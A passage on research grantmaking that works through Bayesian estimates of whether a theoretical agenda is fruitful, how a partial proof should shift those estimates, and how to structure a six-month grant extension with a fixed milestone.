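Suppose that, once the experts have agreed, the agenda has a 10% chance of being fruitful. At the start, the funder wrote down its guesses that a fruitful agenda would have a 33% chance of producing neither result by month 12, and an unfruitful one a 63% chance. Together, these figures give the table's 60% forecast for that outcome. If neither result appears, the chance that the agenda is fruitful falls to 3.3/60, or 5.5%. That is below the break-even chance of 6.7%, so the funder would end the grant if it had no other evidence.

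The theorists must then judge how often a team with an unfruitful idea would have a partial proof this good. If 60% of teams with fruitful ideas would have one, but only 30% of teams with unfruitful ones, the chance that the idea is fruitful rises to 10.4% and the work deserves more time. If the figures are 90% and 80%, because almost anyone could prove the simple case, the chance rises only to 6.1%. The theorists should therefore ask whether the proof overcomes a difficulty that real models share, or works only because the simple model avoids it.

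These figures are too close to settle the matter. Prieto found that predictions in Open Philanthropy's lowest probability band, which averaged 6%, came true about 12% of the time. Those predictions concerned particular events, but grantmakers are unlikely to estimate the fruitfulness of a theory more precisely. The table limits the cost of a wrong guess. If both theorists think the partial proof overcomes a real difficulty, the funder pays $75,000 for six more months, a third of the cost of another full grant.

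The extension needs its own milestone, such as a proof for a model that uses the previous ten words, or a demonstration that the method fails for such a model. The funder should hold the review in month 22 of what is now a 24-month grant, and should agree with the researchers now that another partial proof won't justify a second extension.
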